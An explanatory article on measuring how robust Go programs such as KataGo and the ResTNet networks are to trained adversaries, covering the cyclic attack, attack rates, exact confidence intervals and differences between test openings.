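# Measuring how robust a game-playing program is to adversarial openings: attack rates, sample sizes and differences between openings

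## What an attack rate from set openings measures

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player removes an opponent's connected group of stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it. Programs overtook the best human players in the second half of the 2010s. KataGo is one of the strongest programs that anyone can download. David Wu created it and published it in 2019, and volunteers have continued to train it on their computers since.

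A program can be far stronger than any human and still badly misjudge some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the same opponent loses to amateurs. Robustness here means how well a program plays against an opponent built to find its mistakes. One way to measure it is to play many games from chosen starting positions and count how many the attacker wins. Knowing how far to trust the result takes some understanding of the programs and a little statistics.

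### How the program picks a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning from that position.

A tree search then refines this first impression. The search starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down through positions it has already examined until it reaches a new one. It adds that position to the tree, gets the network's evaluation of it and updates the averages along the path. At each step where it is the program's own turn, the walk takes the move c with the highest score:

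V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, and π(c) is the policy's probability for that move. S(c) is the number of positions examined after c, S(x) is the number examined from the current point x onward, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the walk subtracts the second term and follows the reply with the lowest resulting score for the program.

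When the search ends, the program draws its move at random, with probability proportional to S(c)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the program always plays the move it examined most.

The usual measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. With one visit, the program doesn't search and plays directly from its policy. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, like one of the world's top 500 players with 8 visits, and more than 600 rating points above the best human with 512 visits. A description of the KataGo program tested therefore has to include both the network and the number of visits.

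### The adversary, and why strength does not settle the matter

The program under test is the victim, and it does not change during the games. The adversary is a program trained to beat that one victim. Wang and colleagues built their adversary much like KataGo, but it played its training games against a frozen copy of the victim and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not access the weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

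Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. A later adversary used the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of the victim's stones. Neither adversary plays Go well. On the team's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors, beats the cyclic adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. These are only four games, and the adversaries were predicting Wang's moves as if they were playing KataGo without search. But the team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, and novices beat it there too.

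The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. An ordinary rating list cannot represent this cycle, because it gives each player a single number and predicts the winner from the difference. An opponent rated below amateurs should therefore have almost no chance against KataGo.

Wang and colleagues take their result as evidence that two arguments for the robustness of self-play don't hold for actual programs. The first is that, in theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The second, which Czarnecki and colleagues made in 2020, is that in real games such as Go, circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players get better. A plausible reason the arguments fail in practice is that a program that plays only against itself gets little practice in positions that neither side would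 normally choose.

The underlying theoretical quantity is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent for a particular victim would score, on average, than it would if both sides played perfectly. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, there are no draws and each player has each colour in half the games, perfect play gives each side an average of 1/2, because each has the winning colour half the time. If an adversary's true win rate under these conditions is 97%, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

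Nobody can compute the best opponent in a game with roughly 10^172 possible positions, so a trained adversary's attack rate gives only a lower bound on how often the best opponent would win. A high attack rate establishes a weakness, but a low one may mean either that the victim is robust or that this adversary was the wrong one. For example, when Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found the cyclic attack.

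A high rate needs checking too, since a program that was simply stronger would also win most of its games. Wang and colleagues recorded how much computing the attack needed and looked for the circle of results. Training their passing adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and training the cyclic one took about 14%.

### The opening as a test item

Here, an opening is a fixed position or sequence of moves from which test games start. A tester can give two programs the same opening and can choose one that probes a particular weakness. In a game that starts from an empty board, the adversary first has to create the kind of position the victim misjudges. A set opening can make this step unnecessary and may already contain the trap.

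If the victim's position in a set opening is already beyond saving, every program will lose from it, and the result doesn't measure any program's judgement. A useful opening is one that a competent player could still hold. A set opening may also seldom come up in ordinary games. The attack rate then measures how often the attack succeeds once the victim is in that position, not how often an attacker could get it there.

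If the adversary wins w of n games, the observed attack rate is w/n, which estimates the probability p that it wins a game under those conditions. That probability depends on the opening, the victim and its number of visits, the adversary and its settings, and who plays which colour. For example, Wang and colleagues ran the passing adversary in two ways against the same victim, KataGo with 8 visits. The adversary won 88% of the games when it simulated the victim's search in full, but 15% when it predicted the victim's moves from the policy output alone.

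For p to mean anything as a probability, something has to vary between games. There are several sources of variation:

- With a temperature above zero, the programs draw their moves at random, so a game can branch at any turn.
- KataGo feeds its network a random selection of the eight rotations and reflections of the board and averages the answers, which can shift the policy slightly.
- A search that runs on several processor threads at once can examine positions in a different order each time.
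- The tester may alternate colours, so that the adversary plays each side of the opening.

Without any of these sources of randomness, the two programs are deterministic and always play the same game from a given opening. Thirty wins in thirty such games therefore provide no more information than one win. Alternating the colours would add only one more distinct game. Low temperatures cause a milder version of the same problem, because many games may share most of their moves, so it is worth checking how many distinct games a test contains.

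### The margin of error

Suppose the games do vary, and that each is an independent trial with the same probability p. A single game, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p). The average of n independent games has variance p(1−p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1−p) / n )

In practice, the observed rate is used in place of p. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

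The patched KataGo, playing without search, beat the unpatched version in 456 of 1,000 games. The standard error is √(0.456 × 0.544 / 1,000), or about 0.016, which gives an interval from roughly 42.5% to 48.7%. Since 50% lies outside this interval, the patch probably made KataGo slightly weaker. Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as about equally strong, which is fair for their purposes, but they also found positions in which the patch's rule forces a losing move when passing would win.

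The formula is unreliable when the count is very small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. With zero wins, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the rate is known exactly. Wang and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson, or exact, interval. It contains every value of p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. For 20 wins and no losses, the interval runs from 83.16% to 100%. For the passing adversary's 0 wins in 1,000 games, it runs from 0% to about 0.37%. That estimate is very precise, but the patched program still lost to the next adversary. The interval accounts for chance variation in games against one opponent, but not for the choice of opponent.

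All these calculations assume that the games are independent. If the deterministic pair's thirty identical wins are counted separately, the exact method gives an interval of 88% to 100%, but they amount to one win in one game, for which the interval is 2.5% to 100%. Pooling games from several openings can also make the simple margin too narrow, because games from the same opening tend to end the same way.

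### Two wins in three

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. Three games are too few to measure KataGo's strength with any precision. The exact 95% interval for two wins in three runs from about 9% to 99%, so the result is compatible with Shin losing nine games in ten under the same conditions or winning nearly all of them. The ordinary formula gives 13% to 120%, and the impossible upper limit is a sign that it is unsuitable for such a small sample.

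The terms of the match matter too. Shin had a two-stone handicap, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Guangzhou daily 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values this at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. According to the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Such estimates normally assume that both sides play at the program's own standard, and a human still has to keep the lead for the rest of the game.

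The three games were also not repeats of one trial. According to 羊城晚报, Shin changed plans after a heavy defeat in the first and opened the second with a long established sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Seoul daily 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the comeback to avoiding fights and playing for territory.

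That is ordinary good play by a player who starts ahead and protects the lead. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Shin lured KataGo into a position it misjudges, as an adversarial attack does. More games on the same terms would give a more precise estimate of how Shin fares with two extra stones, but they would not measure KataGo's attack rate against a trained adversary.

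## KataGo and the cyclic attack: win rates from the empty board

Wang and colleagues measured how often trained adversaries beat KataGo, often over a thousand games or more. They started every test game from an empty board, whereas later testers used positions from the published games as openings.

### Training against a frozen victim

The main victim was the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. It has 40 blocks of layers, while the adversary's network has six and needs about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

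The adversary's network started from random values. The team had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, so the network could not start as a copy of KataGo's. The team also hoped that a random start would turn up weaknesses instead of producing another strong Go player. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, and it would normally learn little from such one-sided results. But the team reused KataGo's training method, which also teaches a network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end, and lost games are as useful for that as won games.

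The team also made the victim stronger in steps, a method called a curriculum. The cyclic adversary first played a very early KataGo network without search. Each time its win rate passed 50%, it moved on to a later network, and after ten of these it reached the main victim. From then on, the network stayed the same and the victim's search increased from 2 visits to 4, 8, 16 and eventually 131,072. For most of this stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

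Training the adversary took about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo, but 14% of the computing, because a game takes more computing to generate when the victim searches deeply. The adversary's win rate against a victim with 4,096 visits rose from 64.6% after training with 4.7% of KataGo's computing to 94% with 7.6%.

### From the passing trick to the ring

The passing adversary, which came first, exploited the way computers score a finished game. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. The rules in these games had no such step, and an area with stones of both colours usually counted for neither player. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for large areas that a human referee would have given it.

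This attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the other three. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. Wang and colleagues reject the objection that KataGo was only passing as a polite human would, because they had switched off the options that make it do so and it had trained under these rules, among others. The weakness was shallow, and KataGo was safe from the attack with 32 or more visits.

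The team trained the cyclic adversary against the patched KataGo, which could no longer pass too early. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyses a typical win on the page *Game analysis*. KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chances is above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a small square group that looks dead by normal standards. Around move 74 it begins using those stones to encircle a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop, and it completes the encirclement over the next hundred moves or so. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the group with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that the group cannot be saved, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

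The adversary gives away most of the board to set this up, so its games are rarely close. Among the sample games at 4,096 visits on the team's page *Cyclic attack*, it wins eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can swing widely near the end of a game. In one game the estimate was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and more than 99% at move 254. It went through another such swing before the adversary captured the group at move 273.

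David Wu proposes that a network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring the information comes back round without being recognised as a repeat. The network would then count the same empty neighbouring points several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other while the best move stays the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two very differently. This is good evidence that the ring triggers the error, but it doesn't establish that double counting is the cause. KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022, and the team's page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defences of this kind stop the original adversary but not newly trained ones.

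### From counts to exact intervals

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 36 of 50 games (72%) against the unpatched program with ten million visits. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a confidence interval for both win rates, and the calculation is easier to follow with the smaller sample.

The lower limit is the true win rate at which the adversary would have a 2.5% chance of winning 36 or more of 50 games, which is about 57.5%. At a true rate of 60%, that chance is 5.4%, too high to rule 60% out. At 55% it is about 1%, so 55% is too low. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of 36 or fewer wins is 2.5%, about 83.8%.

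In general, for w wins in n games, the lower limit is the p that solves

Σ (k = w to n) C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k) = 0.025

and the upper limit solves the same equation with the sum running from k = 0 to w. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games are the wins. A computer can close in on the answer by trial, or read it from the beta distribution: the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(w, n−w+1) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(w+1, n−w). Wins come in whole numbers, so the method usually covers the true rate somewhat more often than 95% of the time. The price is a slightly wide interval.

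When the adversary wins every game, only one term of the sum is left, and the equation becomes p^n = 0.025. For 1,048 games, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/1048), or about 99.65%, and the upper limit is 100%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for results like this. If an event has probability q in each game, the probability of not seeing it in n games is (1−q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1−q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1−q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. After 1,048 games without a loss, the adversary's true loss rate is therefore probably below 0.29%. The exact interval extends to 0.35% because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, which changes the 3 to 3.7.

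The rule also helps in planning how many games to play. Showing that a loss rate is below 1% takes about 300 games without a loss, whereas 50 wins in 50 games are still compatible with a loss rate of 6%.

### How the rate changes with search

These are the main results for the cyclic adversary, which used 600 visits throughout. The intervals follow from the counts by the exact method.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Attack rate | Exact 95% interval |
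|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.65–100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.63–100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |

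The drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million is far too large to be chance. The drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance, since the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way. A rate of 76.7% at ten million visits also appears in an appendix to the paper, without a game count, but 50 games are too few to distinguish it from 72%.

Without search, KataGo loses every game to the cyclic adversary and very nearly every game to the passing adversary. At 32 visits the passing adversary no longer works, but the cyclic adversary still wins most of its games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Playing random moves along the edge of the board won 45% of games against the unpatched KataGo without search when KataGo had black, but this stopped working well at 4 visits. An attack rate is therefore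 of very little use without a visit count, and a rate measured without search is weak evidence about the program that people actually play against.

For a given number of visits, KataGo tends to be weaker when it runs on more processor threads. The team used more threads at higher visit counts to finish the games in reasonable time: one at 4,096 visits, 10 at a million and 1,024 at ten million. The adversary might have won fewer games at ten million visits if KataGo had run on a single thread.

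The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more. This may be because KataGo evaluates rings better, but Wang and colleagues point out other possible reasons. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo with more search is also less like the victims the adversary trained against, and it may form fewer rings.

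To separate these effects, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then tested KataGo on those positions with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in none of them at 1,600 visits, in two at 5,000, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. Because the positions were fixed, neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's tendency to form rings could affect them, so search does improve the judgement itself. However, the ten positions all come from lost games, so they don't show how often KataGo goes wrong in general.

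Adding search also helps only up to a practical limit. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and even with a billion visits it chose a losing move in all five. The adversary seems to have learned to set up captures further in advance. In 25 of its wins against ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against a victim with less search, the average was 6.4. Both the adversary and the victim differ between the samples, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the adversary having trained against deep search at the end of its training.

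### Scoring the chosen checkpoint again

During training the team saved many versions of the adversary, called checkpoints, and tested each one in about 50 games against each of several victims. At a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way for 50 games and about 3 points for a thousand. Fifty games are therefore enough to see an adversary go from losing to winning, but not to rank two good checkpoints.

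The best score among many checkpoints is biased upwards, because picking the highest score favours checkpoints that were lucky as well as those that are strong. If 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 90% and each plays 50 games, the highest score will average about 97%. Playing more games with the chosen checkpoint removes the bias only if the new games are counted separately from the ones used to choose it.

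Wang and colleagues played many more games with their strongest checkpoint, for totals of 1,048 and 1,052, but they don't say whether these include the games used to choose that checkpoint. Each total looks like a thousand new games plus about fifty earlier ones, although that is a guess. Including the earlier games would hardly change the result. If the adversary had won all 52 of them at 4,096 visits, it would have won 955 of the other thousand, or 95.5% instead of 95.7%. Selection is even less of a concern for the thousand games against the unpatched KataGo, and the 97.3% can probably be taken at face value, because that victim does not appear in the training curves the team used to identify its strongest checkpoint.

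### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), attacked AlphaZero programs with much the same method. Their attacker also learned against a frozen victim and used the victim's policy to predict its replies. They first tested it on games small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible opponent exactly. Against fairly good but imperfect players of those games, it found between about 95% and 99.9% of the true exploitability.

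In Go, they attacked two versions of AlphaZero, both with 800 visits, whose value estimates had been trained differently. The attacker won roughly 40% of games against the first version and 20% against the second. The first version was still the stronger player, since the second won only 23.25% of the games between them, so a developer choosing by head-to-head results would have kept the more exploitable version.

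A curriculum from 1 visit up to 800 then raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. The published text doesn't give the visit count for that figure. Wang and colleagues read the training curves as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best human; the programs they attacked themselves were much stronger.

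Timbers and colleagues also handled checkpoints differently, reporting the average over the last five updates of the attacker's network instead of picking the best one. This avoids selection bias but may understate what the best attacker could do. They give no game counts for Go, so readers can't calculate exact confidence intervals for the 65% or the 90%.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits (3.5%, exact interval 1.2% to 8.0%) and 8 of 132 against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits (6.1%, interval 2.7% to 11.6%). The intervals overlap heavily, so these games don't show which program is more robust. The team chose the ELF OpenGo games on its page *Transfer* because the adversary won them, so they don't show how a typical game went.

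These rates are lower than 97%, but the adversary was still predicting its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, and the real replies kept differing from its predictions. A human attacker can adjust to the real replies. Pelrine learned the ring strategy from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. The exact interval for this win rate is 68% to 99.8%. Pelrine also beat the same program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

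Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, more than twice as many as it had when the adversary won 6.1% of games. Other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary's low transfer rates are probably due more to its having been trained against KataGo than to the other programs being better at handling rings.

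## ResTNet: 24 openings played 30 times each

An attack rate from the empty board depends on both how often the adversary gets the victim to form a ring and how often the victim then loses that ring. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured only the second, by starting every game from a position where a ring was already forming. Most of the same team later published the work as *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025). None of these Wus is David Wu, who created KataGo.

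### Two networks that differ in three blocks

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each convolutional layer updates a point on the board from nearby points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. In a Transformer block, every point can draw on every other point directly. A large ring can stretch across much of the board, so the team expected a network with some Transformer blocks to evaluate it better. They use the name ResTNet for networks that mix blocks of two convolutional layers, written R, with Transformer blocks, written T.

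The team first tried eleven arrangements of six blocks on a 9 by 9 board. The pattern RRTRRT won the most, 69.4% of 1,500 games against KataGo networks, while six convolutional blocks won 63.1%. The team chose the pattern for its playing strength rather than its attack rate, which avoids the selection bias of reporting the best of many checkpoints.

For the full-size board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks. One, 10R, is entirely convolutional. The other, R3(RRT), has three Transformer blocks, marked T in the sequence RRRTRRTRRT. Training by self-play would have required too much computation, so both networks learned from a million games between strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem. R3(RRT) won 56.7% of its games against 10R, an advantage of roughly 50 rating points.

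### The published rates and their margins

Each network took KataGo's side in 24 openings and played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each.

| Network | Adversary's wins | Published attack rate | Rate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 506 of 720 | 70.44% ± 3.34 | 70.28% |
| R3(RRT) | 174 of 720 | 23.91% ± 3.13 | 24.17% |

The counts are sums of the team's results for the individual openings. They don't quite match the published averages, which equal the mean of openings 2 to 24, probably because someone left out the first row by mistake. Including that row changes nothing important.

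The team doesn't explain the margins, but the ordinary formula reproduces them. For 10R the observed rate is 506/720, or 0.7028, and

1.96 × √(0.7028 × 0.2972 / 720) = 0.0334

The same calculation with 174 wins gives 0.0313. Dividing by 720 treats the games as independent trials with the same win probability, although the 30 games from each opening all involve the same ring.

The games were not copies of each other. The team relied on the adversary's randomness to vary them, and only one of the 48 pairings of a network with an opening had the same winner in all 30 games.

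### Where the openings came from

The team took the openings from the website of Wang and colleagues, whose page *Cyclic attack* shows 24 games. The adversary won all six games against KataGo without search, eight of the ten against KataGo with 4,096 visits and six of the eight against KataGo with ten million visits. Four of the openings therefore come from games in which the attack failed.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose these games. On the site's *Transfer* page they picked games to show the adversary's wins, while on other pages they show random samples or equal numbers of wins and losses. The only visible pattern is that KataGo has each colour in exactly half the games of each group. Someone may have balanced the colours on purpose, or the games may be consecutive ones from matches with alternating colours.

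The ResTNet paper also leaves out several settings that affect the attack rate:

- **Cut-off.** The paper shows the 24 starting positions as diagrams, without the move number at which each game was cut or a rule for choosing it. The repository includes the openings themselves.
- **The defenders' search.** Both networks used tree search, but the paper gives no number of visits. In the code repository of Ju and colleagues, a sample log of 10R playing KataGo shows about 3.5 seconds a move. The example command for the attack test uses the same settings file for 10R, so the search there was probably substantial too.
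- **The adversary's version.** The example commands load the checkpoint with 545 million training steps, which also played the 24 original games. The name of its settings file, which contains "adv600-vm1", suggests 600 visits for the adversary and a one-visit model of its opponent.

Anyone repeating the test should also check the colours, because one example command gives R3(RRT) the black stones in an opening where, according to the command's comment, the network plays white.

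The move at which an opening is cut off probably matters most. In the typical win on the page *Game analysis*, KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189. An opening cut at move 80 of that game would leave the defender more than 50 turns to notice the danger, while a cut at move 185 would leave two or three. After move 189, the test would be pointless. None of the 24 openings seems hopeless, since R3(RRT) won at least half its games from every one. Still, a position winnable against this adversary, which plays ordinary Go badly, might be lost against a good player.

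### What it means to reuse the attacker's wins

Positions from games that an attack has won are a biased sample. Suppose KataGo loses the ring 90% of the time in half of all ring positions and 10% of the time in the other half, for an overall rate of 50%. The harder half would then account for 90% of its lost games, so if KataGo replayed openings drawn only from those games, it would lose 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. A program whose weaknesses were unrelated to KataGo's would still lose at its usual rate on these openings.

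A set like this is hardest on programs that make the same mistakes as KataGo. That could put 10R at a disadvantage, because it is also convolutional. The gap between 10R and R3(RRT) might well be smaller on openings from games that an adversary won against R3(RRT).

There is some evidence that selecting for games the adversary won did not bias the results much. At its measured win rates, the adversary would be expected to win about 21 of 24 random games with this mix of visits, and it won 20 of the 24 on the page. If the team numbered the openings in the page's order, the four from games the adversary lost were no easier for its opponents. The adversary won 74% of its games from those four against 10R, compared with about 70% from the other 20, and 31% against R3(RRT), compared with 23%. Four openings are too few to settle the matter, and the adversary had in any case learned to aim for positions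 that KataGo in particular gets wrong.

### Escaping the trap and being lured into it

The test does not measure whether a network would have reached the trap on its own, which depends on how it usually plays. Another program might deal with the adversary's small square group earlier than KataGo does, or connect its own stones differently, and never form a ring.

This is why 10R's 70% can't be compared with the same adversary's 6.1% against Leela Zero from the empty board. If a program forms a ring in one game in ten and then loses the ring 70% of the time, its attack rate from the empty board is about 7%. Leela Zero could therefore have its low rate even if it were no better than 10R at saving a ring. Likewise, R3(RRT) could do as badly as 10R from the empty board if it formed rings about three times as often. Nobody has published a comparison of those two networks from the empty board.

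The set openings do make the two networks easier to compare. Both face the same positions, so the difference between 70% and 24% can't come from one network forming fewer rings.

### Who owns the ring

The team also tested more directly whether the networks evaluate the ring as dead. They added an output to each network that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for black to −1 for white. They ran it on late positions from the same 24 games, compared the predictions for the ringed stones with the true owner, and averaged the squared errors. The squared error is 0 for a fully confident correct prediction, 4 for a fully confident wrong one, and 1 for a prediction of 0, which favors neither side.

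The average error was 2.58 for 10R and 1.07 for R3(RRT). In half of the games 10R's error was above 3, which means its predictions were confident and wrong for most of the ring. R3(RRT) did much better, but still slightly worse than a constant answer of 0. Its error was below 1 in 13 games and above 1 in the other 11.

10R's error was below 1 in only four games, numbers 15, 16, 23 and 24. Counted from the top of the page *Cyclic attack*, these are exactly the four games that the adversary lost. If the team had numbered the games at random, the chance of such a match would be one in 10,626, so the ownership table almost certainly follows the page's order. 10R seems to predict that a ring is safe more or less regardless of its actual state, which would explain its small errors in these four games, where the ring presumably survived. In the 20 games that the adversary won, the average errors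 were 3.06 for 10R and 1.24 for R3(RRT). In the other four, both networks averaged about 0.2.

Three of those four games look odd next to the attack rates:

| Game | 10R: ownership error | 10R: attack rate | R3(RRT): ownership error | R3(RRT): attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.004 | 80% | 0.052 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.002 | 67% | 0.007 | 37% |
| 24 | 0.001 | 93% | 0.112 | 27% |

10R is almost perfect on the ownership measure in these games, yet it loses most of the games that start from them. The two tables may number the games differently, which could explain the discrepancy. The team doesn't state that the numbering is the same, but the limited information in the repository is consistent with matching numbering. The network plays white in opening 1 and black in opening 4, as KataGo did in the first and fourth games on the page.

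If the numbering is the same, the most likely explanation is that the two measurements use positions from different stages of the game. The ownership test uses a late position, after KataGo had saved its ring using 4,096 visits in games 15 and 16 and ten million in game 24. By then KataGo may have connected the ring to safe stones or captured the stones inside it, which would make the ring easy to judge. The attack test starts earlier, when the defending player still has to find the moves that save the ring. A network that assumes rings are safe will judge the late position correctly but tend to miss those moves, so the same fault could produce both results.

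The ownership output also isn't used directly to choose moves, so a network could predict a ring's ownership correctly and still fail to find the move that saves it. This may contribute, but the published results aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the difference in timing.

Over all 24 games, the ownership error poorly predicts which openings a network loses. Again assuming the same numbering, its correlation with the attack rate is 0.24 for 10R and 0.30 for R3(RRT), and with 24 pairs neither is distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the four games that the adversary lost raises 10R's correlation to 0.53. The same network is better on both measures, and the ownership error plausibly explains why, but running the ownership output on the opening positions would have tested the link much better.

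### One network of each design

The team trained each design once. Their 1,440 games are strong evidence that this particular R3(RRT) escapes this adversary's traps more often than this particular 10R. For conclusions about Transformer blocks in general, however, the sample is one network of each kind, and playing more games would not enlarge it. Training normally starts from random values, so a second 10R would have somewhat different weaknesses, and nobody knows how different its attack rate would be. Details of training can matter a lot, as the twofold difference between Timbers and colleagues' two versions of AlphaZero suggests. To support a claim about architecture, researchers would need to train each design several times and compare the averages, which would be expensive.

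The amount of computing may differ too. On the small board, the mixed six-block network took about 4.6 milliseconds to evaluate a position and the convolutional one 3.1. R3(RRT) probably used more computing per move if the two ten-block networks had equal visits, or examined fewer positions if they had equal time.

The adversary had trained against KataGo, and in the repository's example commands it still uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. Some of R3(RRT)'s advantage may therefore also come from being less like KataGo. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that beat KataGo's latest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did poorly against a very early one. The early network is a far weaker player, so the low attack rate against it is not a sign of better judgement.

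The page *Vision transformer* on Wang and colleagues' site describes another Go program that uses a Transformer, in this case instead of a convolutional network. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ResTNet might also not withstand other kinds of attack, and they leave designing new attacks to future work. They expect that training R3(RRT) by self-play would lower its attack rate further, but they have not tested this.

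## How much the openings differ, and what that does to the margin of error

The published margins for ResTNet, about three points either way, are calculated as if 30 games from one opening were as informative as single games from 30 different openings. Ju and colleagues list the attack rate for each of the 24 openings in an appendix, so this assumption can be checked. All other figures below for the two networks, except the published averages and margins, are recalculated from those rates.

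### Wins out of thirty

Each rate is the share of 30 games that the adversary won. In opening 1, for example, 10R has a rate of 66.67%, which is 20 wins, and R3(RRT) has a rate of 30%, which is 9. All 48 rates correspond to a whole number of wins out of 30.

| Opening | Wins against 10R | Wins against R3(RRT) | Opening | Wins against 10R | Wins against R3(RRT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 13 | 29 | 2 |
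| 2 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 28 | 5 |
| 3 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 17 | 20 | 14 |
| 6 | 26 | 13 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 28 | 12 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| 9 | 27 | 15 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 22 | 28 | 1 |
| 11 | 27 | 1 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 12 | 20 | 1 | 24 | 28 | 8 |

The wins add up to the totals given earlier, 506 of 720 games (70.28%) against 10R and 174 of 720 (24.17%) against R3(RRT). The win rate against 10R ranges from 20% in opening 2 to 97% in opening 13. Against R3(RRT) it ranges from 0% in opening 21 to 50% in opening 9.

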